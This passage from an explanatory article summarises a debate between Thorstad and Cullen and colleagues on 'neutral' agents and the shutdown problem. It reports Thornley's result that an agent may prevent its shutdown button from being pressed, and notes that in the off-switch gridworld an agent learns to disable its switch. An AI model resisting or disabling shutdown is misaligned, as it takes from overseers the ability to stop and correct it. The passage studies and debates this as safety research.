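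Thorstad also questions the theoretical arguments. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from running to the one it expects from stopping. Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what the agent expects and prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An artificial agent could likewise take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, or it could care about doing as people ask.

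This reply works for agents that care at least a little about human wishes. It is weakest for agents whose goals have gone wrong, which are the agents Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality to guard against. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall short of full alignment and still care enough to avoid a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Neither side has direct evidence about how such an agent would behave. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent can learn to disable its switch from an ordinary task reward, without any general wish to survive, but an operator has no way to explain to the agent why it should stop.

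Thorstad's second objection is that a neutral agent gives up reward, because it chooses a short run half the time even when a long one would achieve much more. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4, the neutral agent averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the long run's coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. The loss can grow without limit, though with two run lengths and an even split, the agent always gets at least half the best choice's value. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length.

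Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, but reply that the coin flips belong to training, where the agent can choose its run length directly. Outside training, they argue, a neutral agent should behave much like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment, and such a person can still be good at a job. They have not yet tested this. The same reasoning suggests a drawback, because a neutral robot might not make a detour to recharge if running out of battery counts as a shutdown.
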